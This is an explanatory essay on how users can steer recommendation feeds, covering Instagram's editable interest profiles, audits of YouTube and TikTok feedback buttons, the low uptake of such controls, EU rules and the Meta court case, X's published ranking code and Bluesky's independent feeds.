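*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, October 2026) describes the Meta system that supplies the editable profiles behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm". Each profile is a list of short phrases rather than a paragraph, and Meta's existing recommender still runs alongside it. For example, a user who finds "celebrity gossip" on the list could ask to see less of it and add "bookbinding".

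The gossip entry came from her activity. Software selects a sample of her recent history that covers a range of subjects, groups related events, and passes them to a small language model, which proposes interests. Meta trained this model mainly to get the first ten interests right. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro produced better complete profiles in an offline test, but a separate cost comparison found it about 216 times as expensive to run as a model the size of Meta's.

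A plausible phrase may have little to do with what Ruth watched, so the system searches her history for events that support it. "Celebrity gossip" needs at least three. The same search finds duplicates, because two phrases supported by the same videos probably describe one interest. Raising the requirement from no supporting events to three increased the share of interests that matched a reference profile from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of the reference profile that the list covered fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. Meta chose to leave out many real interests so that the list would contain fewer wrong ones. A language model wrote the reference profiles, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the users would have said.

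Guo and colleagues also asked users directly, and in 7,261 ratings, 393 people judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. This measures errors on the list but not omissions. Of the entries people rejected, 41% were for things they had watched without being personally interested, and 29% were for interests that had passed. If Ruth watched six gossip videos while waiting for a bus, her history would support the gossip entry, but that wouldn't mean she wants gossip videos. The inferred profile describes her revealed preferences in words, and it becomes her own statement only when she corrects or confirms it.

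Once Ruth makes her two edits, the system stores them separately from the inferred interests, and they take priority until she changes them. If she watches another gossip video, the language model can't put the entry back. Radlinski and colleagues had similarly suggested separating what a person has confirmed from what a system has only inferred. Kay's applications could vary the weight they gave a person's own statements, whereas here the user's edits always take priority, at least for what the profile contains.

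### From the stored correction to the feed

Ruth has never watched a bookbinding video, and the system does not require her to have watched one. Both entries must still pass Meta's policy checks, and the editing screen shows an error if a typed interest fails.

The system can search for videos that mention "bookbinding" or related phrases, videos whose embeddings are near that of "bookbinding", or videos similar to those that support the interest. It can also use a generative model to propose candidates. Few videos support an interest at first, so the word and embedding searches supply most of the early candidates. A separate model discards videos that are off topic, and the rest join the ordinary candidates. Ruth can therefore get videos that the usual retrieval would have missed, which addresses the main limitation of browser extensions that rerank a feed.

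The new candidates would still tend to rank low, since nothing in Ruth's history predicts that she will watch them. The system therefore temporarily boosts them and can reserve a few top positions for a recently added interest. Her responses then enter her ordinary history. If she watches the videos, the main recommender should begin to find bookbinding videos on its own.

Boosting every match could fill Ruth's feed with bookbinding, so a counter tracks how much of it she has recently seen, including videos that the ordinary recommender chose. The count fades over time. The system promotes the topic less when the count is high and searches for more when it falls. In a six-day experiment, updating the counter in real time and adjusting the limits reduced Meta's measure of days flooded by one topic by 15.4%. This partly answers requests for variety, but Ruth still can't ask for bookbinding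 to make up a tenth of her feed.

When a user suppresses a topic such as celebrity gossip, a filter removes retrieved videos in that topic's cluster, but similar videos outside the cluster can still reach her through ordinary recommendations. Guo and colleagues tested an additional step that ranks these similar videos lower.

### How much the edits changed

Instagram users who added interests and then watched more than ten videos were shown at least one matching video the same day for an average of 79.6% of those interests. A language model that examined the videos judged that 87.2% of those shown for an added interest were on topic. Such videos made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users with an added interest.

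Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so Guo and colleagues measured the system's effect by randomly dividing users into five groups and removing its layers one after another.

| Layer removed, in order | Further loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted topics | No measurable change |
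| Searches for the added interest | 13.7 points |
| All of the above | 33.5 points |

The experiment defined delivery slightly more narrowly than the 79.6% figure did. If the two are roughly comparable, about 46% of added interests would have received a matching video that day without the system. People may often add topics they already watch, and a popular topic can turn up by chance. The 33.5 points are therefore a better estimate of the system's contribution than the 79.6%.

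The measured contribution of each layer depends on the order in which the layers are removed. Reserved positions are useful only if there are suitable videos to put in them, so removing the searches first would probably have made the reserved positions look less important. The result does show that Meta had to change retrieval, ranking and placement for a phrase added to a profile to have its full effect.

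For suppressed interests, ranking similar videos lower reduced the share that reappeared by 11.8% on the first day, 21.8% after one week, 15.3% after two and 24.0% after four, relative to the existing filter alone. If 50 out of 100 suppressed interests had reappeared with the filter alone, the extra step would have cut that to about 44 on the first day and 38 after four weeks. Guo and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, so the figures don't show how often someone who asks for less celebrity gossip still gets it.

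People's reactions to the videos they had asked for were mixed:

| Reaction on Instagram Reels | Videos matching an added interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points higher | – |
| Viewing time per video | 10% lower | – |

A platform would conclude that people had asked for the wrong things if it judged these videos by viewing time, but the right things if it judged them by likes and deliberate feedback. The comparison was not randomised. Videos on a new topic may be less well matched to the person's taste, which would explain some of the skipping without any conflict between what people say and what they want. Guo and colleagues did not ask users whether they preferred their feeds after the edits, which would be the most direct test.

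### The roll-out and the requests it refused

Instagram began testing a feature called Your Algorithm in October 2025 on Reels, its feed of short videos, according to Social Media Today. The feature launched that December. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* describes a summary of a person's top interests, with boxes for typing topics they want to see more or less of. The feature reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reported that an edit applies to all three places.

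Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, presented the feature as a way to restore control that users had lost to recommendation feeds. He wrote that people had once shaped what they saw by choosing whom to follow, but "as recommendations took over the main feed that tool quietly stopped working". In the most popular comments on one of his posts about the feature, commenters asked Instagram to show people the accounts they follow.

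Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?* reported that the Instagram version of Your Algorithm rejected both "posts from people I follow" as an interest and a request for fewer ads. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* described an earlier test in which the reporter typed "ads" into the list of things to see less of and got an error suggesting she try another topic. The list did accept "sponsored content" and "AI", though she suspected that "AI" would affect videos about AI and not videos made with it. She also added "snowboarding", and the next time she opened Reels, the first clip had that label but showed freestyle skiing.

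The refusals have at least two possible explanations. One is that a system built to match videos to topics has no obvious way to handle "people I follow", which describes a relation between the viewer and an account. But Instagram already stores which accounts each person follows, so it could add such a control. Another is that Meta earns money from advertisements and would lose some of it if people could remove them. The reports don't establish which explanation applies to which request, but they show that the company decides which requests the system acts on, even though people can type anything into the box.

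Facebook introduced its own version in October 2026. Meta announced that people could add topics and describe in their own words what they wanted to see, and that recommendations would adjust within the same session. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Their answers could explain the choice, since the buttons don't record a reason.

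### Topics in place of values

These profiles mostly let people list topics. CLEAR searches for videos that match a phrase, discards those that are off topic, and counts as successful if the remaining videos match. This works well for "bookbinding". If Ruth typed "honesty", though, it would probably find videos about honesty, when she wanted restorers who don't damage clocks for the camera. The reporter who asked for less "AI" had the same problem, because it is easier to match a video's subject than the way it was made.

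A value applies across topics, so for someone who wants respectful argument, the system would need to detect respect in posts on any subject and use it in ranking. The value sliders tested on X do this, although with considerable error. Guo and colleagues report no comparable test, and their measures would not detect a failure, because a video of two people insulting each other about tax policy could count as a success for someone who had added "tax policy" to their profile.

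Users may later be able to make more flexible requests. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* reported that Mosseri had promised controls for "moods, vibes, or content types". Facebook users can already describe what they want more fully in a text box. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, gives the example of asking for more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos, which specifies the kind of post as well as its topic. It is harder to test whether such a system can handle a request for "more intellectually stimulating recommendations". Zhou and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't cover that request because no database records which films satisfy it.

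### The part of the model that stays hidden

CLEAR shows people a ranked selection from a larger set of interests, and Guo and colleagues state that it does not reveal the recommender's entire internal state. Users cannot see the embeddings or the predictions of clicks and viewing time. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* lists the topic control as one of several ways to influence recommendations, and also describes the predictions that help to select posts. Meta's Facebook announcement mentions "thousands of other signals" used in its ranking.

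Even using all the interests it had kept, the system could connect only 54.4% of the events in people's histories to at least one of them. The other events can still influence the ordinary recommender, which learns from behaviour without having to describe it in words. If Ruth pauses on videos of people arguing, the recommender may show her more of them even though "arguments" never appears in her profile, so she would have no entry to delete.

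Ruth's correction about celebrity gossip has a similar limit. It changes her profile at once, but the main recommender has still learned from the gossip videos she watched. This is probably one reason suppressed interests return, and why Meta tested a further step to rank similar videos lower. In the design Radlinski and colleagues proposed, deleting the phrase would have removed the information from the only model the recommender used. Meta's design avoids the loss of accuracy that Penaloza and colleagues found when text replaced ratings, but Ruth can't tell from her profile how much of her feed still depends on what she watched.

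## Whether people use platform controls and whether the controls work

Ruth can correct her profile only if she finds it and thinks editing it is worth the trouble. Most people don't use such tools. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms at their workshop said that at most a few percent of users actively used controls over ranking, not counting the choice of whom to follow. Research from 2022 estimated that between one and ten percent of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. A Facebook analysis from the same year found that people used positive reactions about 200 times as often as negative ones.

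A control that few people use can still improve the feed for people who never touch it. Few Facebook users pressed the small X that hides a post, but Facebook used signals like this to predict what users would dislike and added those predictions to its ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts fell by 8–10%. However, some people report or block posts to hurt an opponent, so some platforms cap the influence of these signals.

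### Placement and defaults

Some platforms have tried to increase use of their controls by introducing them when people sign up, prompting people to use them, or putting them on every post. One platform increased use as much as tenfold this way. But if only 0.5% of people had used a control before, a tenfold increase would still leave 95% not using it.

Defaults can matter even more. An internal Meta document from 2021, which became public in a lawsuit brought by Massachusetts, compared two defaults for a setting that hides like counts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on.

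The second figure implies that about 65% of people switched the counts back on. If the two groups were otherwise alike, roughly 1% wanted the counts hidden enough to act, 65% wanted them visible enough to act, and the remaining 34% would have kept either default. Most people were therefore willing to change a setting when they disliked the default. This may not hold for ranking controls, because hiding like counts doesn't affect ranking and people may notice missing counts more readily than a slightly worse feed. Still, 0.72% was far too low an estimate of how many people would accept hidden counts, and 35% would be too high an estimate of how many actively wanted them hidden.

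Instagram does not appear to have published how many people use Your Algorithm. Meta's figures on how often added interests reach the feed cover only people who had added one. Social Media Today predicted in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that people wouldn't use it, but said in a later article that it would be interesting to see the data.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature has not been easy to find. In June 2026, PetaPixel's *Instagram Wants to Expand ‘Your Algorithm’ That Curates Your Feed* (2026) located it in the top right-hand corner of the search page. Instagram was then considering letting people open it by pulling down the home screen, and placing links to it between and beneath videos. If use rises after such a change, some of the earlier neglect was probably due to placement.

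### Mozilla's audit of YouTube

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a report for Mozilla, is the best-known test of whether controls work. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed the RegretsReporter browser extension between December 2021 and June 2022. The study randomly assigned volunteers to six groups, five of which saw a "Stop Recommending" button that the extension added to YouTube videos. For four of these groups, the button sent YouTube one of the site's own signals, such as "dislike" or "not interested". For the fifth, it did nothing. The sixth group did not see the button.

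Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If someone rejected a vaccine video and was then recommended a cat video, a song and another vaccine video, that made three pairs. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar, so only the pair of vaccine videos would count here.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* analysed about 163 million pairs. Research assistants, 24 in all, judged 44,434 of them, and a model estimated the similarity of the rest. Mozilla chose most of the assistants' pairs to include many likely matches. The assistants classed 22% of their pairs as bad, whereas the model estimated that about 2.3% of all pairs were bad in the group whose button did nothing.

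The effect of a control is the proportional fall in this rate:

reduction = 1 − r / r₀

Here r is the share of bad recommendations among people whose button sent the signal, and r₀ is the share among people whose button did nothing. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a web summary of the audit, gives the reductions for the high-risk pairs that the assistants judged.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
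|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |

YouTube objected that the study ignored how its systems work. Its spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*).

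This answer is reasonable for some of the pairs. One volunteer rejected a video about twist endings in horror films and later got one about opening scenes in horror films. Mozilla counted this as a failure, but the volunteer may have disliked only the first video. Mozilla acknowledged that a single press may not justify suppressing a topic. But people can't tell from the label "not interested" how much it covers, so someone trying to avoid war footage may expect the button to do far more than YouTube intends.

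The reply is less convincing for "Don't recommend channel" because that is a clear instruction. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the share of recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%, though people would expect it to fall to zero. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through search, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

Tubefilter (2022) also cautioned that the volunteers had chosen to install the extension and that Firefox competes with Google's browser, Chrome. The volunteers may well have been unusual, but random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair.

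### Later audits

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found a much larger effect. They used software to run fake YouTube accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then tried to get that topic out of their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the recommendations on that topic from the homepage.

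Liu and colleagues collected their data in August 2022, only two months after Mozilla finished, so the difference in results probably comes from the methods. Their accounts pressed the button whenever the homepage showed a video from a listed channel, then refreshed the page and repeated this without watching anything in between. The Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, while continuing to use YouTube. The button may therefore work for someone who uses it persistently but do little when pressed once. Even repeated use hardly changed the recommendations shown beside a playing video, which Mozilla had also found harder to influence than those on the homepage.

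A more recent audit of TikTok's mobile app, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), trained accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts. This let the researchers start several accounts from the same history and treat each one differently.

In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The accounts that used the "Not interested" button had watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so in this test the button had more effect than the viewing. In ten of 15 further runs, the button worked better than skipping, and in the other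 five it worked about as well. But people can reach it only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some of the accounts stop rejecting the topic and start watching videos about it again. They counted a relapse when such an account got significantly more videos on the topic than an account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping, of 5 runs | Relapses after "Not interested", of 5 runs |
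|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness | 4 | 2 |
| Sports betting | 2 | 1 |

Bringing back a topic that a user has refused can be reasonable. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have regained their interest, and a feed that ignored this would be annoying. But for someone trying to give up gambling, watching a few betting videos in a weak moment could undo 200 videos' worth of refusals. TikTok can't distinguish these cases from viewing alone, but it could ask users or let them make a refusal permanent.

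The fake accounts in both studies were more single-minded than real people. Those on TikTok didn't take up a new interest to replace the old one, and they never liked, shared or commented on anything. The audits show that the buttons can work, but not how well they work for someone who presses them only occasionally.

### Steering by clicking and skipping

Many people try to influence their feeds without using the platform's controls. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Interviewees clicked on posts to see more like them and quickly skipped others to see fewer like them. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, because people deliberately use ordinary behaviour to signal what they want.

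Users pressed buttons such as "Not interested" mainly to remove inappropriate posts and make the feed more relevant. They also clicked and skipped deliberately to make the feed more relevant, which was particularly important to people who wanted more variety, since few platforms offer a button for that. The paper opens with a design student called Ariela, who finds her feed repetitive and skips videos she would normally enjoy, hoping that Douyin will show her something else.

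Ariela's skip is closer to a stated preference than a revealed one, but in the data it looks the same as a skip by someone who dislikes the video. A system that treats it as dislike may give her the variety she wants, or it may infer that she no longer likes cats. Counts of button presses also miss skips like hers, so more people try to shape their feeds than the few percent who use ranking controls. Interviews with 34 active users can't show how many more.

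The TikTok audit suggests that this approach partly works, since skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos. TikTok also recommends it. Kaplan and colleagues quote the company's advice that the best way to shape the feed is "to simply use and enjoy the app". People who follow this advice have to watch videos that match the preferences they want to have, and one evening of careless viewing can give the recommender misleading data.

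### Declared interests and reading in a news app

Even a control that changes the recommendations may not change much of what a person reads. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined records from January to June 2026 from a mobile news app that requires new users to choose their interests and lets them revise those choices later. Park compared users' declared interests, the articles the app recommended to them, and the articles they opened.

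For 77% of the 698 people with enough data, the category they opened most was among their declared interests. Many of these matches would have happened by chance, because one category accounted for 69% of all clicks. When Park compared people's most-opened category with someone else's declared interests, 62% still matched.

A stricter measure divides the number of categories that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either:

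J = |declared ∩ most read| / |declared ∪ most read|

If Ruth declares science, culture, sport and local news but mostly opens local news, crime and politics, one of the six categories is in both lists, so J is 0.17. The average in the app was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled interests. Declared interests therefore partly predicted what people read, but they missed most of the categories.

The link between recommendations and reading was also weak. Of the clicks that Park could compare with a list of recommendations from the same day, 11.3% were on an article in that person's list, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. About two thirds of all clicks came through headline sections, and others came through category pages and the home feed. Even perfect control over the recommendation list would not have affected most of this reading.

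Park's records can make people seem to ignore more of the variety in their news recommendations than they did. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations and a far larger share of clicks, but people had many more recommendations than clicks, and a small sample tends to look less varied. When Park compared equal numbers of each, most of the gap on one measure of variety disappeared, although clicks were still somewhat more concentrated.

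The study covered a single app. The app kept only each person's latest profile, so Park couldn't see whether people had edited their interests to match their reading. The lists recorded what the app had prepared, not what appeared on the screen. Reading outside declared interests doesn't mean the app failed, because few people would list floods as an interest but most would open a story about a nearby flood.

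### Why so few people use the controls

One explanation for low use is that people don't much want control. Social Media Today argues that most people just want to open an app and start scrolling, and that they ask for controls mainly for reassurance. Mozilla's study gives this some support. Its volunteers had made the effort to install a tool for rejecting videos, but only 6,147 ever rejected one, about a third of those who had the button (roughly a sixth of all volunteers never saw it).

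*Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports Adam Mosseri's claim that satisfaction also drops sharply on a chronological feed. If true, this is a reason to doubt that most people want a chronological feed, but it is not much evidence about whether they would like to remove a topic such as celebrity gossip from their current one.

The other explanation is that the tools are hard to find, tedious to use and have too little effect to be worth the effort. In a survey of 300 American adults, Liu and colleagues found that 44% didn't know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Of those who did know, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or almost half of everyone surveyed. This is far more than the few percent that platforms report, partly because the survey counted anyone who had ever pressed the button, while the platforms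 counted active users.

Convenience also mattered in Mozilla's experiment. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, and the added button took one. People with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without it. The difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. When Mozilla excluded everyone who gave feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. People with the button did not watch significantly less, so it had no obvious downside for YouTube.

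Popowski and colleagues write that users overwhelmingly want more influence over their feeds, but saying so takes no effort. The small study by Goyal and colleagues has the same problem. None of its ten participants said they would never use the controls again, but they were predicting their own behaviour after a single session.

The evidence most strongly supports the view that people would use controls more if they were better designed. It doesn't show that most people would use them regularly, but regular use may not be necessary. Someone might want to correct their feed only twice a year, such as after a bereavement or an election, and want the controls to work when they do.

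A long experiment could test whether weak tools or lack of interest better explains low use of controls, by randomly varying how easy a control is to find and whether it has any effect. If weak tools are the main problem, people with a working control should keep using it for months after people with a placebo have given up. If people have little interest in control, use should fade in both groups, however prominent the button. Mozilla's audit had most of the necessary groups, including one whose button did nothing, but its participants were volunteers, and a platform could run the test on people who had not volunteered.

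Counting how often people press a control would not be enough, because a control that works leaves them with less to correct. The platform would also have to ask a random sample of users whether they were still getting recommendations they didn't want. If most of those who said yes had seen a working control and ignored it, that would be good evidence that they didn't care enough to use it.

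## Control through law, published code and independent feeds

Instagram, YouTube and TikTok decide how prominent most of their user controls are and what those controls affect, but European law now requires the largest platforms to offer users at least one choice. Some outsiders have tried to check rankings by reading published code, and others run their own feeds.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

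Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. According to the copy of the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these parameters must explain why the system suggests certain information, and must include the most significant criteria. X could tell Ruth that it ranks posts by how likely she is to like, answer or share them. The article doesn't clearly require X to say how much each prediction counts, for example that a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like.

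The terms must also list any options for changing the parameters. Platforms with such options must let people switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach. As DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains, the requirement to offer an option comes from Article 38, which covers only platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommenders must have at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which roughly means the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. Platforms usually comply by offering a chronological list of posts from followed accounts, though a list of the most popular posts in the country would presumably also qualify.

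Refusing profiling is different from correcting a profile. If Instagram's profile of Ruth wrongly includes an interest in celebrity gossip, she can switch to the unprofiled feed to get rid of the gossip, but she would also lose the strangers' posts about clock restoration that she enjoys. She would rather delete one entry and keep the rest, and neither article gives her a right to do that. European data protection law separately lets people see and correct their personal data, but a copy of her embedding would be no use to her.

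### Bits of Freedom against Meta

In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's apps offered a chronological feed, but it was not prominent, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after the user closed them. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam. It asked for an urgent ruling because the Netherlands had an election on 29 October.

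The District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that someone who moves from one part of an app to another has not decided to go back to profiling, and that people will get tired of making the same choice every time they open an app. The court ordered Meta to remember the choice, and to put the switch within easy reach on Facebook's home page, in the Reels sections of both services and on the home page of Instagram's Android app. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

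Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the election that had made the case urgent, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the case changed nothing before the vote. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, but about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judgment is limited as a ruling on the DSA because Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the law, saying it would argue the point in full proceedings. The remaining issues were mostly urgency and penalties.

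The courts also did not decide how good the unprofiled feed has to be. Bits of Freedom complained that people who switched lost some of the app's functions, but it made no claim based on this, so the judges made no order about it. A platform could therefore obey these orders with a feed that few people would want to keep.

Meta appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in May 2026. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders. Checking this had taken months. Meta released the changes in stages and showed different users different versions of the interface, so an unexpected screen could have been an experiment, a bug or a breach of the orders.

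The orders cover only users in the Netherlands (CNA, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). Elsewhere in the EU, the European Commission is mainly responsible for enforcement against the largest platforms. By July 2026 it had not published an official interpretation of what counts as an easily accessible control. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid checkmark, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that the decision did not concern ranking. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.

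Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they have won. Meta could now partly answer this by comparing Dutch users, who since January 2026 have had a switch that keeps their choice of feed, with users in Belgium, who presumably still have the old one. If far more Dutch users now keep the unprofiled feed, the old design partly caused the earlier low use.

### What X's code shows and leaves out

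No law made X publish its ranking code, so the company could stop at any time. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported criticism of the January 2026 release, which lacked the current ranking weights. The August release, which included them, was 10 to 15 times larger, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. External researchers had trained and run the scoring model themselves before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026).

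| What determines a post's place in Ruth's feed | In the August 2026 release? |
|---|---|
| The steps of the ranking process and the formula for the score | Yes |
| The ranking weights, such as 0.5 for a like | Yes |
| The numbers that X's working model learned in training | No |
| The data it learned from | No |
| The Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules | No |
| Ruth's own history and X's predictions about her | No |

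The second and third rows are easy to confuse because engineers call both kinds of number "weights". People at X choose the few dozen ranking weights, while training produces the model weights, which are used to turn Ruth's history into predictions. Anyone can now see how much a predicted like counts, but Ruth can't find out whether X put her chance of liking the clock post at one in ten or one in a thousand. The researchers who trained their own copy could confirm that the design works, but a copy trained on different data would make different predictions about her.

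The release is more useful for questions about the design itself. Li and Gao could test the lower weight on replies in their simulation because X had published it. The "Under the Hood" page gives people data about themselves only as authors. The clock restorer might learn from it that a label is limiting his reach, but Ruth can't use it to find out why she is seeing his post. X is testing the page on a random selection of accounts at least a year old, so not everyone who posts enough can use it yet.

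Readers don't always learn more about how a feed ranks posts when a platform publishes more code. Bekavac and Mayer compared how X's 2023 and 2025 releases treated authors who pay for a blue checkmark. The 2023 code multiplied these authors' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 code, these boosts were absent or inactive, but the ranking model received the author's checkmark status as an input. Readers of the 2025 release could therefore see that the model might use the checkmark, but not how much it affected a post's score. Measuring that effect would require scoring the same posts with and without the checkmark on X's working model.

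The 2025 release also contained unused code from the 2023 system, including a setting that let verified authors' posts more easily reach people who didn't follow them. An auditor who didn't check whether the code was still in use could have accused X of something it had stopped doing. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

Article 40 of the DSA may offer a way around some of these gaps. It gives approved researchers access to non-public data they need to study the risks a large platform creates for society. It doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer think nothing in it rules code out, and they intend their list of 13 missing pieces as a guide to what researchers should request. Such access would let researchers check the ranking without relying on X's goodwill, though it wouldn't let Ruth change it.

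### How an independent feed works on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders do the selecting. It has had custom feeds since 2023, and anyone can make one. A feed about clock repair would work like this:

1. Posts on Bluesky are public, and anyone's software can receive them as people publish them.
2. The feed's creator writes a rule, such as "include posts with the hashtag #clockrepair, except those from these known spammers".
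3. A server applies the rule to new posts and stores the matches. The creator can run this server but usually relies on a free tool. One such tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024.
4. The creator publishes an entry for the feed, with its name, a description and the address of the server.
5. Ruth finds the entry and pins it. Whenever she opens the feed, Bluesky asks the server for a list of posts, fetches them and displays them in the order given.

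The creator therefore selects the posts, usually on someone else's server, and Bluesky delivers the result. Ruth subscribes to the feed's entry rather than to a fixed rule, so the creator can change what she gets without telling her. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed a creator who had turned a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another creator worried that someone could quietly buy a popular feed and use it to promote their own agenda.

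Ruth can't edit the rule behind someone else's feed. Her main option is to leave the feed, which is easier than leaving Instagram because she keeps her account and the people she follows. If the clock feed fills up with advertisements for watches, she can complain to its creator, find another feed or build her own with a tool such as Bonsai.

Some feeds publish their rules in full, which lets subscribers check whether a feed still works as described but also lets spammers see which words to use. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing samples of the posts that a feed includes and leaves out, which would give subscribers a fair idea of the rule without revealing the keywords.

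### Who keeps the feeds running

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and collected data on 88,302 feeds. They used likes as a stand-in for subscribers because Bluesky doesn't publish who has pinned a feed. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Ten of the 24 creators interviewed ran feeds with at least 1,000 likes, so the interviews mostly cover feeds far more popular than usual.

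Some feed creators wanted to supply useful posts, and tended to set up a rule and leave it alone. Others wanted to build a community, which took much more work. They welcomed newcomers, dealt with spam and argued about what belonged. One sent thousands of messages to people who posted about a fandom, explaining feeds and how to set up an account, and admitted this couldn't go on. Feeds whose creators also posted in them had a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies per post, compared with 1.6 for the others. The creators' effort may have produced some of that difference, but creators may also be more willing to work on feeds that are already lively.

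Hardly anyone was making money from independent feeds. The creator of one of the largest news feeds earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from advertisements and gave away roughly half of it. Advertisements made up about 2% of the feed's posts. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds had relied on about 150 donors and a $1,000 grant from Bluesky, but as use grew, donations stopped covering server costs. If this developer stopped running the tool, thousands of feeds could stop working at once, including many whose creators wouldn't know how to move them.

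Feed creators also depend on Bluesky, which held 98.9% of users' data in 2024 and decides how easily people can discover feeds. One creator complained that a new account still sees the same top feeds as two years ago. For a long time, only Bluesky's own Discover feed could use detailed records of what people clicked and viewed. Bluesky has begun to share this data with feed developers, and one creator said the change finally made "real recommendation work" possible.

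As the researchers were finishing their paper, a personalised feed called For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. They see this as a sign that even an open system reproduces the kind of feed it was meant to replace. It might equally mean that people like personalised ranking but would rather have someone other than the platform do it. The researchers didn't interview any subscribers, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

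### The argument over middleware

Researchers call independent services of this kind middleware because they sit between the platform and its users. A few companies now decide what billions of people see. Supporters of middleware argue that if outsiders could choose what appears in feeds, they would have to compete for users, and a civil rights group, a newspaper or a parents' association could each offer a feed that reflected its own values. Governments would also find it harder to suppress a view, since they could no longer do it by pressuring two or three firms.

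The most serious objection concerns privacy. A service needs data on what people click to rank well, and each additional service that holds this data could leak or sell it. Without interaction data, independent feeds on Bluesky were worse than Bluesky's own Discover feed. Once Bluesky began to share the data, one of the tool developers said they would prefer that nobody collected it at all. A feed that uses only public posts avoids the privacy problem but has less information about its readers.

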